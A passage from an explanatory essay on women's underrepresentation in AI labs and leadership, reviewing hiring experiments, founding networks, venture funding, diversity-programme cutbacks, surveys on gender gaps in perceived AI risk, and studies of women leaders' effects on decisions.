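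The argument over national differences is harder to settle. In *The Gender-Equality Paradox in STEM Education* (2018), Stoet and Geary reported that women made up a smaller share of science and technology graduates in countries with more gender equality. They suggested that women in richer, more equal countries feel freer to follow their interests, while women elsewhere choose technical degrees for economic security. Richardson and colleagues (2020) could not reproduce the results from the published description. Stoet and Geary then issued a correction explaining that they had used a ratio of women's and men's tendencies to take such degrees, not women's share of graduates. Richardson and colleagues also found that the pattern depended on which index of equality they used.

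Whether Sweden fits the gender-equality paradox, in which more gender-equal countries tend to have a smaller share of women in technical fields, depends on the measure. Sweden ranks near the top in Europe for gender equality, but *AI's Missing Link* (Pal, Lazzaroni and Mendoza, 2024) reports that women make up only 22.4% of its AI workforce, among the lowest shares in the EU. Yet women earned 40% of Sweden's bachelor's degrees in computing, the highest share in the OECD comparison and nearly twice the average. If Swedish women avoid AI, a general dislike of computing doesn't seem to be the reason.

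### Hiring experiments

Experiments can test for discrimination directly by giving employers identical applications under a man's or a woman's name, but the two most famous ones had opposite results.

In *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students*, Moss-Racusin and colleagues (2012) asked 127 science professors to assess a student's application for a job as a laboratory manager. The application was the same for everyone, except that half saw the name John and half saw Jennifer. The professors rated John as more competent and employable, and offered him an average salary of about $30,200, compared with $26,500 for Jennifer. Female professors favoured John as much as male professors did.

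*National hiring experiments reveal 2:1 faculty preference for women on STEM tenure track* (Williams and Ceci, 2015) asked 873 professors to choose between candidates for a junior professorship. The professors preferred women to equally qualified men by about two to one, except for male economists, who showed no preference.

Both results could be right. The student in the first experiment had a mixed record, which left room for stereotypes to influence the ratings. The candidates in the second were outstanding, and a department short of women might have been eager to hire one. But the first result is undermined by a replication in which Nathan Honeycutt, Lee Jussim and colleagues repeated the laboratory manager experiment with a much larger sample and found a preference for the woman.

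Experiments with real employers have found a similar pattern. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2023) combined 85 studies in which researchers sent out more than 360,000 job applications between 1976 and 2020. Employers used to favour men for male-dominated jobs, but this bias faded and had slightly reversed by the end of the period.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that recruiters routinely reject applicants for having women's names. It is weaker evidence about frontier labs, which these experiments did not cover and which often recruit through colleagues' recommendations. Experiments with fictitious applications also can't measure who hears about a job, who is recommended for it or who is promoted five years later.

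### Between the technical staff and the C-suite

The pipeline explanation is weakest at executive level. At AI companies, women hold 27% of AI jobs but 13% of C-suite AI jobs, so women in that workforce are only about 40% as likely as men to hold a C-suite post. Even with the narrowest candidate pool, in which only 17.3% are women, women would be about 71% as likely as men to reach the C-suite. An executive also doesn't necessarily need an AI doctorate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left university without a degree, and Anthropic's Daniela Amodei studied English literature.

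Small disadvantages can add up to a gap this large. Suppose there are four promotions between an ordinary AI job and the C-suite, and women are 80% as likely as men to get each one. Women's share would fall from 27% to 23%, 19%, 16% and then 13%. But in LinkedIn's figures, the sharp drop comes only at the last step. That fits an obstacle near the top better than a steady disadvantage, though the figure for directors and above isn't limited to AI companies.

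The people who choose executives may overlook women already doing senior work. Some women at OpenAI made this complaint after Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems, left in late 2024. The Information reported that a staff member sent a memo to other women there. She argued that managers should do more to put women and non-binary staff into visible leadership posts, because many already played a big role behind the scenes. Two former OpenAI employees also told the outlet that some women thought management was doing too little to promote and keep them.

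The memo is rare first-hand evidence from inside a frontier lab. But it gives one employee's view, and OpenAI has not published the promotion records that could test it. A test would need to examine whether women waited longer for promotion, or left sooner, than men with the same experience and performance.

Ambition might also matter. Rogelberg (2026), in *If you take your foot off the pedal at all*, quotes a recruiter who said at an event that only 36% of working women had considered or wanted to become a chief executive. Without the figure for men, we can't tell whether women want the job less, since most men may not want it either. Hayden Brown, who runs the freelance marketplace Upwork, said at the same event that she had not thought of becoming a chief executive until the chair of the board suggested it. If that is common, any gap in ambition could partly result from companies encouraging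 fewer women.

Women are underrepresented at the top of business generally. Their share of C-suite and board roles in large companies has stalled at about 30%, and 56 of the Fortune 500 have a woman as chief executive. AI's gap is probably in part the same one, made worse by a smaller pool of women with technical backgrounds.

### Long hours and children

Work at a frontier lab can demand very long hours. In February 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on its Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity, and recommended coming to the office at least every weekday. Such a schedule is harder for anyone who looks after children, and women still do more of that work. Vargas-Solar (2025), in *Bridging the Divide*, adds that the pandemic increased women's caring duties and left them less time to retrain for technical jobs, but does not estimate how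 much this affected AI.

Better data exist for science and engineering as a whole. In *The changing career trajectories of new parents in STEM*, Cech and Blair-Loy (2019) followed US STEM professionals who had their first child. Within several years, 43% of the mothers and 23% of the fathers had left full-time STEM work.

If everybody in a workforce that was 27% female had a child and left at those rates, women's share of those remaining would be

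(0.27 × 0.57) / (0.27 × 0.57 + 0.73 × 0.77) ≈ 21.5%.

That accounts for about 40% of the gap between 27% and 13%. It probably overestimates the direct effect of departures, because many people don't have children. But it leaves out parents who stay and turn down the jobs with the longest hours, which may be the ones that lead to the C-suite.

Remote work might help some women stay, but it could also slow their careers. Bowman cites figures showing that 68% of women in technology prefer remote or hybrid work, compared with 55% of men, and notes that time in the office can help people find mentors and get promoted. A lab that rewards time in the office could therefore promote fewer women without anyone intending to.

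### Founders and their contacts

Founders choose one another, usually without advertising. *The Structure of Founding Teams* (Ruef, Aldrich and Carter, 2003) studied 816 teams starting businesses in the US and found far more single-gender teams than chance would produce. Frontier labs also grew out of personal connections. Anthropic's founders had worked together at OpenAI, and two of them are siblings. Demis Hassabis met one DeepMind co-founder, Shane Legg, at a university research unit and knew the other, Mustafa Suleyman, through family.

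Recruiting through personal networks can reduce women's share further. Suppose that 18% of the people in a field are women, and that everyone is twice as likely to know a given person of their own gender as one of the other. Women would then make up about 10% of a typical man's contacts and 31% of a typical woman's. A man who chose co-founders at random from his contacts would pick women about half as often as if he chose from the whole field.

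The founding record doesn't show whether this happened. Women took five of the 43 founding places at the best-known labs, or 12%, which is between the 10% expected from men's contacts and the 18% expected from the technical field. If each place independently had an 18% chance of going to a woman, the chance of five or fewer women would be about 19%, which is too high to rule out luck. With the 34% pool, the chance would be less than one in a thousand. The places weren't independent, and the calculations use US shares for labs in Britain and China too. The results suggest that the scarcity of women founders needs little explanation beyond the scarcity of women in technical AI work, if that is the right pool.

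When a lab promotes few women, fewer women also gain the experience and contacts they need to start the next generation of labs. Murati and Weng, for example, gained theirs at OpenAI before leaving and helping to found Thinking Machines.

### Venture funding

Founders also need money, and men make up 82% of decision-makers at US venture capital firms with at least $50 million under management (Lazarus, 2026, *Venture dollars to female founders doubled to a record $73 billion*).

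Companies with a woman founder received a record 27.7% of US venture capital in 2025, but that includes $30 billion for Anthropic and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Excluding that money from both the women-founded total and the national total lowers the share to about 18.5%. Lazarus gives 18.4% for 2022 and 22.8% for 2023. The comparison is rough, because those earlier years include their own large deals, but it shows no sign of a broad improvement.

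Scale AI's inclusion is especially misleading. Its woman co-founder, Lucy Guo, left in 2018 (WLRN, 2026), but the company is still counted, so money it raised seven years later appears as funding for a woman founder.

The number of deals gives a better idea of how many women get funding. It fell from 5,113 in 2021 to 3,148 in 2024, according to PitchBook's *2024 US All In*, and Lazarus reports that it fell again in 2025. Fewer companies of every kind got funding after the 2021 boom, but women-founded ones have also received a smaller share of deals in recent years, according to a PitchBook dashboard (2019) with data to May 2026. Companies founded only by women did worst, taking about 2% of venture funding in 2022. In 2025, their funding and deal count both fell more steeply than those of mixed teams.

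Funding totals can't show whether investors discriminate, because women and men may propose different kinds of company. Experiments that hold the proposal constant have produced conflicting results. Brooks, Huang and colleagues (2014) had people watch identical pitches narrated by a man or a woman, and 68% chose to fund the man's. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship*, sent 80,000 emails about fictitious start-ups to 28,000 real investors, and emails from women received about 9% more expressions of interest than emails from men. The second experiment is more realistic, but replying to an email doesn't commit an investor to anything, and investors might still treat women differently when they decide how much to invest.

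Venture funding probably explains little of the gender imbalance at the top of the older labs, because Elon Musk and other wealthy backers supported OpenAI at the start and a Chinese hedge fund created DeepSeek. It matters more for newcomers, since training a frontier model now costs far more than most founders can raise. Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines, raised $2 billion in its first round in 2025, the largest seed investment ever, before it had a product. This shows that a woman can raise that much, but Murati had already been OpenAI's chief technology officer, a post very few people of either gender have held.

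### The retreat from diversity programmes

Several AI companies cut back their efforts to recruit women and minorities in early 2025, starting with Meta. In a January memo, its head of human resources, Janelle Gale, cited a changing legal and political landscape and announced that the company would end its diversity training and its rule that managers consider a diverse set of candidates for each opening. Meta had already ended its representation goals for women and ethnic minorities. Gale wrote that such goals could give the impression that the company made decisions based on race or gender, which she said it had never done.

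Google told staff in February that it would stop setting hiring targets for under-represented groups. In 2020 it had aimed to increase their share of its leadership by 30% within five years. It said it was reviewing its programmes in light of recent court decisions and presidential orders that applied to it as a federal contractor. One order, which President Trump signed in January 2025, requires contractors to certify that they run no diversity programmes that break anti-discrimination law.

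OpenAI made a smaller, or at least less explicit, change when it replaced a web page about its commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion with one about building "dynamic teams". A reworded page is much weaker evidence of a change in hiring than the memos at Google and Meta.

Supporters of the retreat from diversity targets argue that numerical targets can push managers to choose between applicants on the basis of sex, which US law forbids, and can lead colleagues to doubt whether a woman earned her post. In 2024 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, announced that his company would hire only for "merit, excellence, and intelligence". He argued that this would naturally produce a varied workforce, because no group has a monopoly on talent. Meta hired him the next year to lead its AI work.

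Wang's argument depends on employers recognising merit accurately and on talented people hearing about the jobs. The hiring experiments give some support to the first assumption, at least for written applications. The second is harder to defend in a field that recruits through personal contacts. Meta's rule about considering diverse candidates was one way to widen the search without lowering the standard.

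Some of the programmes may not have been worth keeping. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) compared employment records from 708 US workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the number of women in management. Making particular people responsible for progress, such as a task force or a dedicated manager, worked better. On that evidence, Meta lost little by ending its diversity training but may have lost more by disbanding the team in charge of its diversity work.

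The retreat cannot explain why the labs started with so few women, since nearly all the labs were founded, and most of their early leaders chosen, before 2025. Its effect on later appointments is still unclear. Rogelberg reports that women's share of board seats at large US companies recently fell for the first time in more than a decade. Kelly Baker, the head of human resources at the financial company Thrivent, told Rogelberg's colleague Claire Zillman that organisations "aren't quite as focused" on developing women leaders. But a weak job market could also have slowed promotions, and neither Baker's remark nor the board figures distinguish its effect from that of the retreat.

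## Do women and men judge the risks of AI differently?

On average, women in the US are more pessimistic about AI than men, and the gap is wider among AI specialists than among the public. But surveys usually ask whether AI will do more good than harm, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. There are also no public data comparing the views of women and men who work at frontier labs.

Long before modern AI, psychologists studied how women and men judge hazards such as nuclear waste and pesticides. Their explanations for the gender gap in these judgments imply different predictions about the women who lead AI labs.

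### The white male effect

*Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reports that women rated health risks higher than men did, as dozens of earlier studies had found. The paper uses a telephone survey of 1,512 English-speaking adults across the US, conducted in the winter of 1992–93. Respondents rated 25 hazards, including nuclear power, pesticides, suntanning and stress, on a four-point scale from almost no risk to high risk.

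The new finding was that the gap between men and women differed by race. White men rated all 25 hazards as less risky than white women did. Among people of colour, men and women gave similar ratings, with a significant difference only for stress. The tendency of white men, on average, to rate many hazards as less risky than everyone else does became known as the white male effect.

The researchers found this pattern by accident. Paul Slovic recalls in Science News' *Risky Business* that they "just happened to run the data by race and gender". Patterns found this way often fail to reappear, but Finucane and colleagues (2000) found this one again in a new national survey, reported in *Gender, race, and perceived risk*.

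Flynn and colleagues also asked whether white men in general rated risks a little lower or a minority rated them much lower. From the 616 white men in the sample, they removed the lowest scorers one at a time until the average of the rest matched everyone else's. They had to remove 246 men, or 40%, though later papers usually say 30% or a third. People often cite this result as proof that a distinct group of unusually fearless white men accounts for the whole gap.

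The method doesn't prove that a distinct group exists, because it would produce a low-scoring minority even if there were none. Suppose white men's ratings followed a bell curve with an average 0.64 standard deviations below everyone else's. Setting aside the lowest-scoring 40% of them would then raise the average of the rest to match everyone else's. About 160 of the other 873 respondents would have scored as low as the men set aside, but only 124 did. Low scores were therefore only slightly more concentrated among white men than a simple shift would produce.

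The 246 men still differed from the other respondents in ways that could affect decisions about technology. They were more likely to have a degree (43% versus 26%) and to be politically conservative (48% versus 33%). More of them trusted the experts and engineers who build, run and regulate nuclear plants (63% versus 40%). They were also more likely to accept that society may impose a very small risk on people without their consent (32% versus 21%).

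Somebody with these views would probably be more willing to release a powerful AI model if the engineers said it was safe. But gender is a poor predictor of who holds these views. Most of the white men were not in the low-scoring group, and 101 white women scored as low as the men in that group.

### Power or identity

Flynn and colleagues thought their results counted against a biological explanation, because a biological difference between men and women should also appear among people of colour. They suggested that white men may worry less about hazards because they more often create, manage and benefit from them. Men of colour and women have less control over dangerous technologies and gain less from them, so they have more reason to worry.

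The survey could not fully test this idea. Gender and race still predicted people's ratings after the researchers controlled for income, education, politics and how much control people felt they had over their health. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) looked more directly at whether feeling vulnerable explains the gap, and vulnerability seems to explain only part of it.

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) offer a rival explanation in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*. They argue that people tend to dismiss evidence of danger when it threatens the way of life that gives them their standing. For example, a man whose standing in his community comes from running a factory has a motive to doubt that factories poison rivers.

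To test this, they surveyed 1,800 Americans about the dangers of pollution, guns and abortion. They also measured two aspects of each person's outlook: whether they favoured hierarchy or equality, and whether they thought people should fend for themselves or depend on one another. An earlier draft, *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (2005), reports that gender and race affected risk ratings only in combination with particular outlooks. The sceptics were white men who favoured hierarchy and self-reliance. Under the theory, women can also judge risks in ways that defend their own standing. For example, a woman who has built her life around a traditional family role has a motive to see abortion as dangerous.

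If power explains the gap, a woman who joins the leadership of a frontier lab should move towards the men's view of the risks, because she now controls the technology and profits from it. If identity explains it, her view should also be similar to theirs, because her standing, like theirs, depends on building AI. Either way, a survey of women outside the lab would overestimate how cautious she is.

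A problem for the identity explanation is that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People protecting their standing would be unlikely to describe their own work as a possible cause of extinction. A defender of the explanation could reply that the warning makes the people who claim they can manage the danger look more important.

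### Sweden

If inequality causes the gap, a more equal country should have a smaller one. Olofsson and Rashid (2011), in *The White (Male) Effect and Risk Perception*, tested this with a national survey of 1,472 people in Sweden and found no significant difference between women and men. People with foreign backgrounds did see more risk than native Swedes, which they attribute to discrimination. Olofsson and Rashid propose replacing the term "white male effect" with "societal inequality effect".

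The result fits the power explanation well, but evidence from one country is not conclusive. Olofsson and Öhman (2015) used Swedish surveys from the same period and found that whether women or men gave higher ratings depended on the type of risk. Men rated familiar risks and dreaded risks lower than women did, but rated risks classed as controlled higher. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall average, so Swedish women and men may have disagreed more than the first study suggests.

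### What the public thinks of AI

The newest detailed figures on gender come from a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 22% of men and 11% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 36% of men and 43% of women expected a negative effect. Most of the rest expected an equal mix of the two. Women were also more likely to think AI was advancing too quickly (68%, against 58% of men).

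Women's lower use of AI probably doesn't fully explain their greater scepticism. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found that 22% of men and 12% of women in 2024 expected AI to be good for the country. The share of women who use chatbots then rose from 28% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, almost level with men's 50%, but the gap in optimism hardly changed. Men still use chatbots more often and say they have heard more about AI, so familiarity could explain some of the remaining gap.

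Most men aren't enthusiastic either. In June 2026, 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, and only 9% were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

The white male effect doesn't seem to extend to AI, at least in its original form. In the 2024 survey, 54% of white adults were more concerned than excited, compared with 47% of Black adults, 47% of Hispanic adults and 28% of English-speaking Asian adults. McClain and colleagues do not give separate figures for white men, but the share who were mainly concerned was nine points higher among women than among men overall. If the same gap held among white adults, about half of white men would be mainly concerned, slightly more than among Black or Hispanic adults overall.

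### When the benefits are certain

In a *PNAS Nexus* study, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues investigated why women are more sceptical of AI. They recruited 3,049 people in the US and Canada from an online panel that anyone can join, according to *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). In November 2023, participants rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits.

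Asked whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits, women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. Both averages are just below the midpoint of the scale, so neither group as a whole agreed that the risks are greater. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) describes women as 11% more likely to think the risks outweigh the benefits, but the 11% is how much higher women's average score was than men's.

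The researchers also measured people's general attitude to risk by offering a hypothetical choice between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. The two options are worth the same on average, so choosing the guaranteed money suggests a dislike of risk. More women than men chose the guaranteed money. Among people who chose the gamble, women and men rated AI about equally risky, and the gap appeared only among those who chose the guaranteed money.

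The second part of the study was an experiment in which each participant read about a company considering generative AI and the probability that adopting it would create more jobs than it destroyed. The researchers varied that probability from 100% to 30%. When job gains were certain, women and men supported the plan equally. As the probability fell, women's support dropped faster, and at 30% it averaged 2.63 out of 5, compared with 2.98 for men.

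Magistro concludes that the gap comes from aversion to uncertainty. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because a lower probability of job gains also makes the plan worse. A company with a 30% chance of creating jobs offers poorer prospects than one with a 50% chance, but its outcome is no less predictable. Women may instead have cared more about the likely job losses, which would also be reasonable, since the researchers found that women without degrees tend to work in jobs more exposed to automation.

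The study's two findings have opposite implications for frontier labs. Leaders never know for certain that a new model will do more good than harm, so they make decisions under conditions like those in which women were more sceptical. But people who leave secure jobs to found a company or join a young one are probably comfortable with risk, and the study found no gender gap among such people.

### AI specialists

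Surveys of people who work on AI are better evidence about the labs. Alongside their survey of the public, McClain and colleagues questioned 1,013 US-based specialists who had presented or published work at one of 21 AI conferences. The women in this group were more pessimistic than the men on all the general questions.

Percentages alone make the two groups hard to compare, because specialists of both sexes are much keener on AI. One solution is to suppose that each group's attitudes follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that everyone above a certain point gives the same answer. If *p* is the share of each sex who give it, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations is

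*d* = Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into a position on the standard bell curve. The table gives each distance as a positive number, and women were more pessimistic in every row.

| Answer in 2024 | Public: men / women | Estimated *d* | Specialists: men / women | Estimated *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over 20 years | 22% / 12% | 0.40 | 63% / 36% | 0.69 |
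| More excited than concerned | 15% / 7% | 0.44 | 53% / 30% | 0.60 |
| More concerned than excited | 46% / 55% | 0.23 | 11% / 24% | 0.52 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 31% / 18% | 0.42 | 81% / 64% | 0.52 |

In every row, the gap between women and men is wider among specialists. You would expect a narrower gap if AI simply attracted everyone above a certain level of enthusiasm, because the women and men who entered the field would then have similar views.

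AI specialists as a group are much less worried about AI than the public. Even women who specialise in AI were about half as likely as men in the general public to be more concerned than excited (24% against 46%). A lab that wanted a more worried voice would therefore be more likely to find one among men in the general public than among women in the field.

The gap may be wider among specialists because women and men in the field do different kinds of work. The 21 conferences included large technical meetings, business events and several meetings about ethics, fairness and social effects. Suppose that 60% of the women but only 20% of the men worked on social effects, and that 25% of people in that area were optimistic about AI, compared with 65% of people in other areas. Then 41% of the women and 57% of the men would be optimistic, even if women and men in the same area had identical views.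 That would account for 16 of the 27 points in the first row of the table. The survey does not report answers by gender and field together, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The respondents may also be unrepresentative, since only 12% of the specialists invited took part. Of those, 21% were women, or about 213 people. The 27-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, but it could be exaggerated if worried women and enthusiastic men were especially likely to respond.

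Few of the specialists had jobs like those at a frontier lab. Two-thirds worked at colleges or universities and about a fifth at private companies. The company employees were more likely than the academics to be optimistic (63% against 55%), and far fewer of them lacked confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly (39% against 60%). If women were also 21% of the company group, that group included only about 45 women.

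Studies of other scientists also suggest that expertise doesn't remove the gap. *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic, 1997) compared female and male physical scientists. Flynn and colleagues note that the women rated the risks of nuclear technology higher, even though they knew physics. Kahan and colleagues add that the gap appears even among scientists who specialise in assessing risk. These findings rule out the idea that women worry only because they don't understand the technology. But they may not apply to the technical staff of AI labs, who have all chosen to work on AI, whereas most physical scientists have not chosen to build reactors.

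### Present harms and catastrophe

A person's overall judgement of AI combines at least three things: how much good they expect from it, how much they worry about its current harms, and how likely they think a catastrophe is. Women and men could differ on one of these and agree on the others.

In the survey of specialists, women were far more likely than men to be highly concerned about bias, the misuse of personal data and people getting inaccurate information from AI. They were somewhat more concerned about people losing touch with each other (45% against 35%). But women and men were similarly concerned about job losses and about criminals or others using AI to impersonate people. A general tendency to worry would not easily explain this pattern, because the women's greater concern was fairly specific to certain risks.

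Among the specialists, half of the men thought that the people who design AI take women's experiences and views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 27% of the women. This is some of the best evidence for the first step of the strong claim, that a group made up mainly of men can miss things that women notice, but it doesn't show who is right about the products.

None of the specific concerns in the survey involved losing control of AI or human extinction. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the best-known survey on those questions. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The headline results do not separate women's answers from men's.

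That survey does show why you can't infer someone's estimate of catastrophic risk from their general optimism about AI. About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5% or more. Conversely, it is common for a researcher to think AI is making society less fair but regard extinction as science fiction.

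Women in AI could be more pessimistic than the men overall but consider catastrophe less likely. This would happen if a larger share of the women worked on present harms and people in that area tended to be sceptical about extinction risk. Recruiting more women from that area might then lead a lab to spend more on preventing bias and less on preventing a loss of control.

The closest evidence on catastrophe shows only a tiny gap, in a survey of about 1,150 people who were not selected for expertise in AI. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (2025) measured several kinds of anxiety, including fear that machines will revolt against humans. On this measure, women averaged 3.10 (SD 1.20) and men 2.95 (SD 1.28). That makes *d* about 0.12, which implies that the two distributions overlap by about 95%. A randomly chosen woman would be more fearful than a randomly chosen man about 53% of the time.

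Men were more anxious than women about AI taking their jobs and about interacting with it, but these differences were also small (*d* below 0.2). Even in the general population, women do not seem to fear every aspect of AI more than men do.

### Willingness to take risks

Some arguments about women in leadership rest on a different claim, that men are more willing to take risks. Being willing to take a risk is separate from judging how dangerous it is, since a climber can know exactly how dangerous a mountain is and still climb it.

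James Byrnes, David Miller and William Schafer combined the results of 150 studies in *Gender Differences in Risk Taking* (1999). Men took more risks on average, but the overall effect size was only 0.13. The gap varied a lot by activity. For example, it was larger for risks involving physical skill and close to zero for smoking.

Economists had often found larger differences in experiments with money, but later reviews cast doubt on how general those differences are. Julie Nelson re-examined 35 studies in *Are Women Really More Risk-Averse than Men?* (2015) and found that women's and men's choices overlapped far more than the published summaries implied. She also argued that researchers tended to emphasise results that matched the stereotype and play down the rest.

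Antonio Filippin and Paolo Crosetto reached a similar conclusion in *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes* (2016). They collected data from 54 experiments, with about 7,000 participants, that all used the same method. Each participant made a series of choices between a safer gamble and a riskier one, with the odds changing each time. Fewer than one in ten experiments found a significant gender difference. The pooled data did show one, but it was negligible in size.

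Filippin and Crosetto found that gender differences tended to appear in tests that offered a safe option and kept the probabilities fixed. The choice between $1,000 and a coin toss for $2,000 in the *PNAS Nexus* study is such a test. Some of the difference in general risk aversion that Borwein and colleagues report may therefore reflect a preference for guaranteed outcomes. Leaders of frontier labs rarely have a guaranteed outcome available. Even holding a model back is risky, because a less careful rival might get ahead.

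A small average gap also does little to explain why so few founders are women. Suppose men's appetite for risk is 0.13 standard deviations higher than women's on average, and founding a frontier lab takes an appetite for risk that only the top 1% of men have. About 0.7% of women would qualify, so women would make up 41% of the eligible group. They have held only 12% of the founder positions at the best-known labs.

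### The people who run a lab

Nobody has asked a representative group of lab leaders these questions, so any estimate of the gap among them must come from other groups. The gap among AI specialists gives a plausible upper estimate, and the small gap in fear of a machine revolt gives a lower one. The true gap could also be zero or reversed. In Sweden, for instance, Renée Adams and Patricia Funk found that women on company boards were slightly more willing to take risks than the men.

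If the all-male board of eight in the earlier example replaced four members with women, and the largest gap among specialists (*d* = 0.69) applied in full, its average pessimism about AI would rise by about 0.35 standard deviations. That would be a meaningful change, because it matches the chance variation between boards of this size. With a gap of 0.12, the rise would be only 0.06.

The higher figure probably overstates the effect. It comes from a question about whether AI will be good for the country, whereas a board deciding on a release has to judge the dangers of one model. It may also reflect the kinds of work that women at the conferences did. The senior women OpenAI hired came from finance, marketing and sales, so there is no particular reason to expect them to share the views of researchers who study algorithmic bias.

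A lab that wants leaders who take a particular danger seriously can ask candidates about it directly. Their answers and their records in earlier jobs would be much better evidence than their gender. The case for more women is stronger when a lab doesn't know which dangers it is missing, because it can't screen for the right concerns. The survey of specialists gives some support for this argument on bias and the misuse of personal data, where women's and men's concerns differed most. It provides no support on catastrophe because it included no questions about it.

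## Do companies and teams decide differently when women help lead them?

A leader's gender can change what an organisation does. The clearest evidence comes from India, where the law has required some village councils, chosen at random, to be led by a woman. In companies, the effects are much harder to find. Women on boards differ from men in some of their values, but adding more women has had no clear effect on companies' risk or value. Experiments on small teams have produced mixed results.

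### Village councils in India

Organisations that choose women as leaders may already differ from those that choose men, so comparing the two reveals little about the effect of women's leadership. In India, a 1993 constitutional amendment required states to reserve a third of village council headships for women. Officials listed the councils by an old administrative number and reserved every third one, so reserved and unreserved councils were alike on average except in who could lead them.

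In *Women as Policy Makers* (2004), Chattopadhyay and Duflo surveyed 161 councils in a district of West Bengal and 100 hamlets in a district of Rajasthan. Over about two years, West Bengal villages under councils whose leadership was reserved for women had an average of 23.8 drinking-water facilities built or repaired, compared with 14.7 under other councils. In Rajasthan, the averages were 7.3 and 4.7. Women collect the water in both places, and they raised water issues with their councils more often than men did.

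The results for roads show that women leaders did not simply spend more on everything. In West Bengal, women do much of the paid work on roads and complained about them more often than men did, and roads were better where a woman led the council. In Rajasthan, men travel further for work and complained about roads more, and roads were slightly worse where a woman led. One prediction failed, because women leaders in West Bengal did not provide noticeably less irrigation, even though men there asked for it far more often than women did.

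The women were also poorer, less educated and less experienced than the men who led other councils, so gender might not have been the cause. Chattopadhyay and Duflo therefore compared them with men who were also new to the job, men whose seats would be reserved for women at the next election, and men who held seats reserved for disadvantaged castes and tribes. The results hardly changed. The women leaders were no more responsive than men to what women in a particular village had asked for, but they served women better because they wanted the same things as other women.

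This is strong evidence that putting women in charge can change decisions, but the conditions made a change unusually likely. Women and men in these villages did different daily work, so they needed different things from the council. The quota also brought in women who would almost never have won otherwise, since women led only 6.5% of the unreserved councils in West Bengal. A woman who reaches the top of a frontier lab has passed through years of selection, and it is much less obvious how her priorities would differ from those of her male colleagues. The closest parallel is a lab dividing a fixed budget, such as computing power, between safety research and new products.

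Even in politics, studies don't always find a difference. *Tokenism or Agency?* (Ban and Rao, 2008) found that women leading reserved councils in southern India performed no differently from men. *Does Gender Matter for Political Leadership?* (Ferreira and Gyourko, 2014) compared US cities where a woman narrowly won the race for mayor with cities where a woman narrowly lost. The mayor's gender had no effect on the size of local government, what it spent money on, or crime. One possible reason for the US result is that American residents and businesses can move to the next town if they dislike a mayor's policies, whereas Indian villagers mostly can't. Customers and staff of frontier labs can also leave for rivals.

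### What women directors value

Company directors have gone through a selection process more like the one at a lab. *Beyond the Glass Ceiling* (Adams and Funk, 2011) reports a 2006 survey of directors and chief executives of publicly traded companies in Sweden. The questionnaire went to all 1,796 of them, and 628 replied. It contained 40 short descriptions of people, such as someone who wants to be rich or to protect the weak. Respondents rated how similar they were to each person, and Adams and Funk combined the ratings into scores for ten values.

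Among directors who did not represent employees, women scored higher than men on benevolence (care for people close to them) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature), and lower on power. These gaps were about 0.55, 0.49 and 0.40 of the standard deviation among all respondents, larger than most of the gaps in attitudes to risk.

Women in the general Swedish population also scored higher than men on benevolence and universalism and lower on power. But they valued tradition more than men did and excitement less, and among directors both differences were reversed. This counts against a simple version of the selection argument, in which women who reach the top think like the men there. Selection had reversed the gender difference in taste for novelty, but female directors still showed more concern for other people than male directors did.

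The questionnaire also asked how much of a 1,000,000-kronor lottery prize people would put into an investment that was equally likely to double or halve. On average, the women said they would invest about 60,000 kronor more than the men. The effect size is about 0.2, but the evidence is weak, because a gap this large would appear in almost one sample in ten even if there were no real difference. Among the employee representatives on the same boards, women were if anything less willing to gamble than men. So what women add to a board may depend on how they get onto it.

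These values might matter more to a lab than attitudes to risk do. Adams and Funk describe a related study in which directors judged dilemmas from real court cases that set shareholders' interests against those of other groups, such as employees. Women sided with the other groups more often than men did. A lab's leaders face a similar conflict when a profitable model could harm people who aren't its customers. But the directors had no money at stake when they answered a questionnaire, and a vote to delay a release might cost a lab billions of dollars.

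### Boards and company risk

US companies with more women on their boards tend to have steadier share prices. *Women on board* (Sila, Gonzalez and Hagendorff, 2016) examined whether the women were the reason, using data on 1,960 companies from 1996 to 2010. The main analysis excluded banks and utilities.

The steadier prices could have at least two other explanations. Women might prefer to join safe companies, or safe companies might be more willing to appoint them, in which case low risk would lead to the appointments instead of resulting from them. Or some other factor could affect both risk and appointments. For example, a company that takes social responsibility seriously might attract women directors and also avoid scandals that damage its share price.

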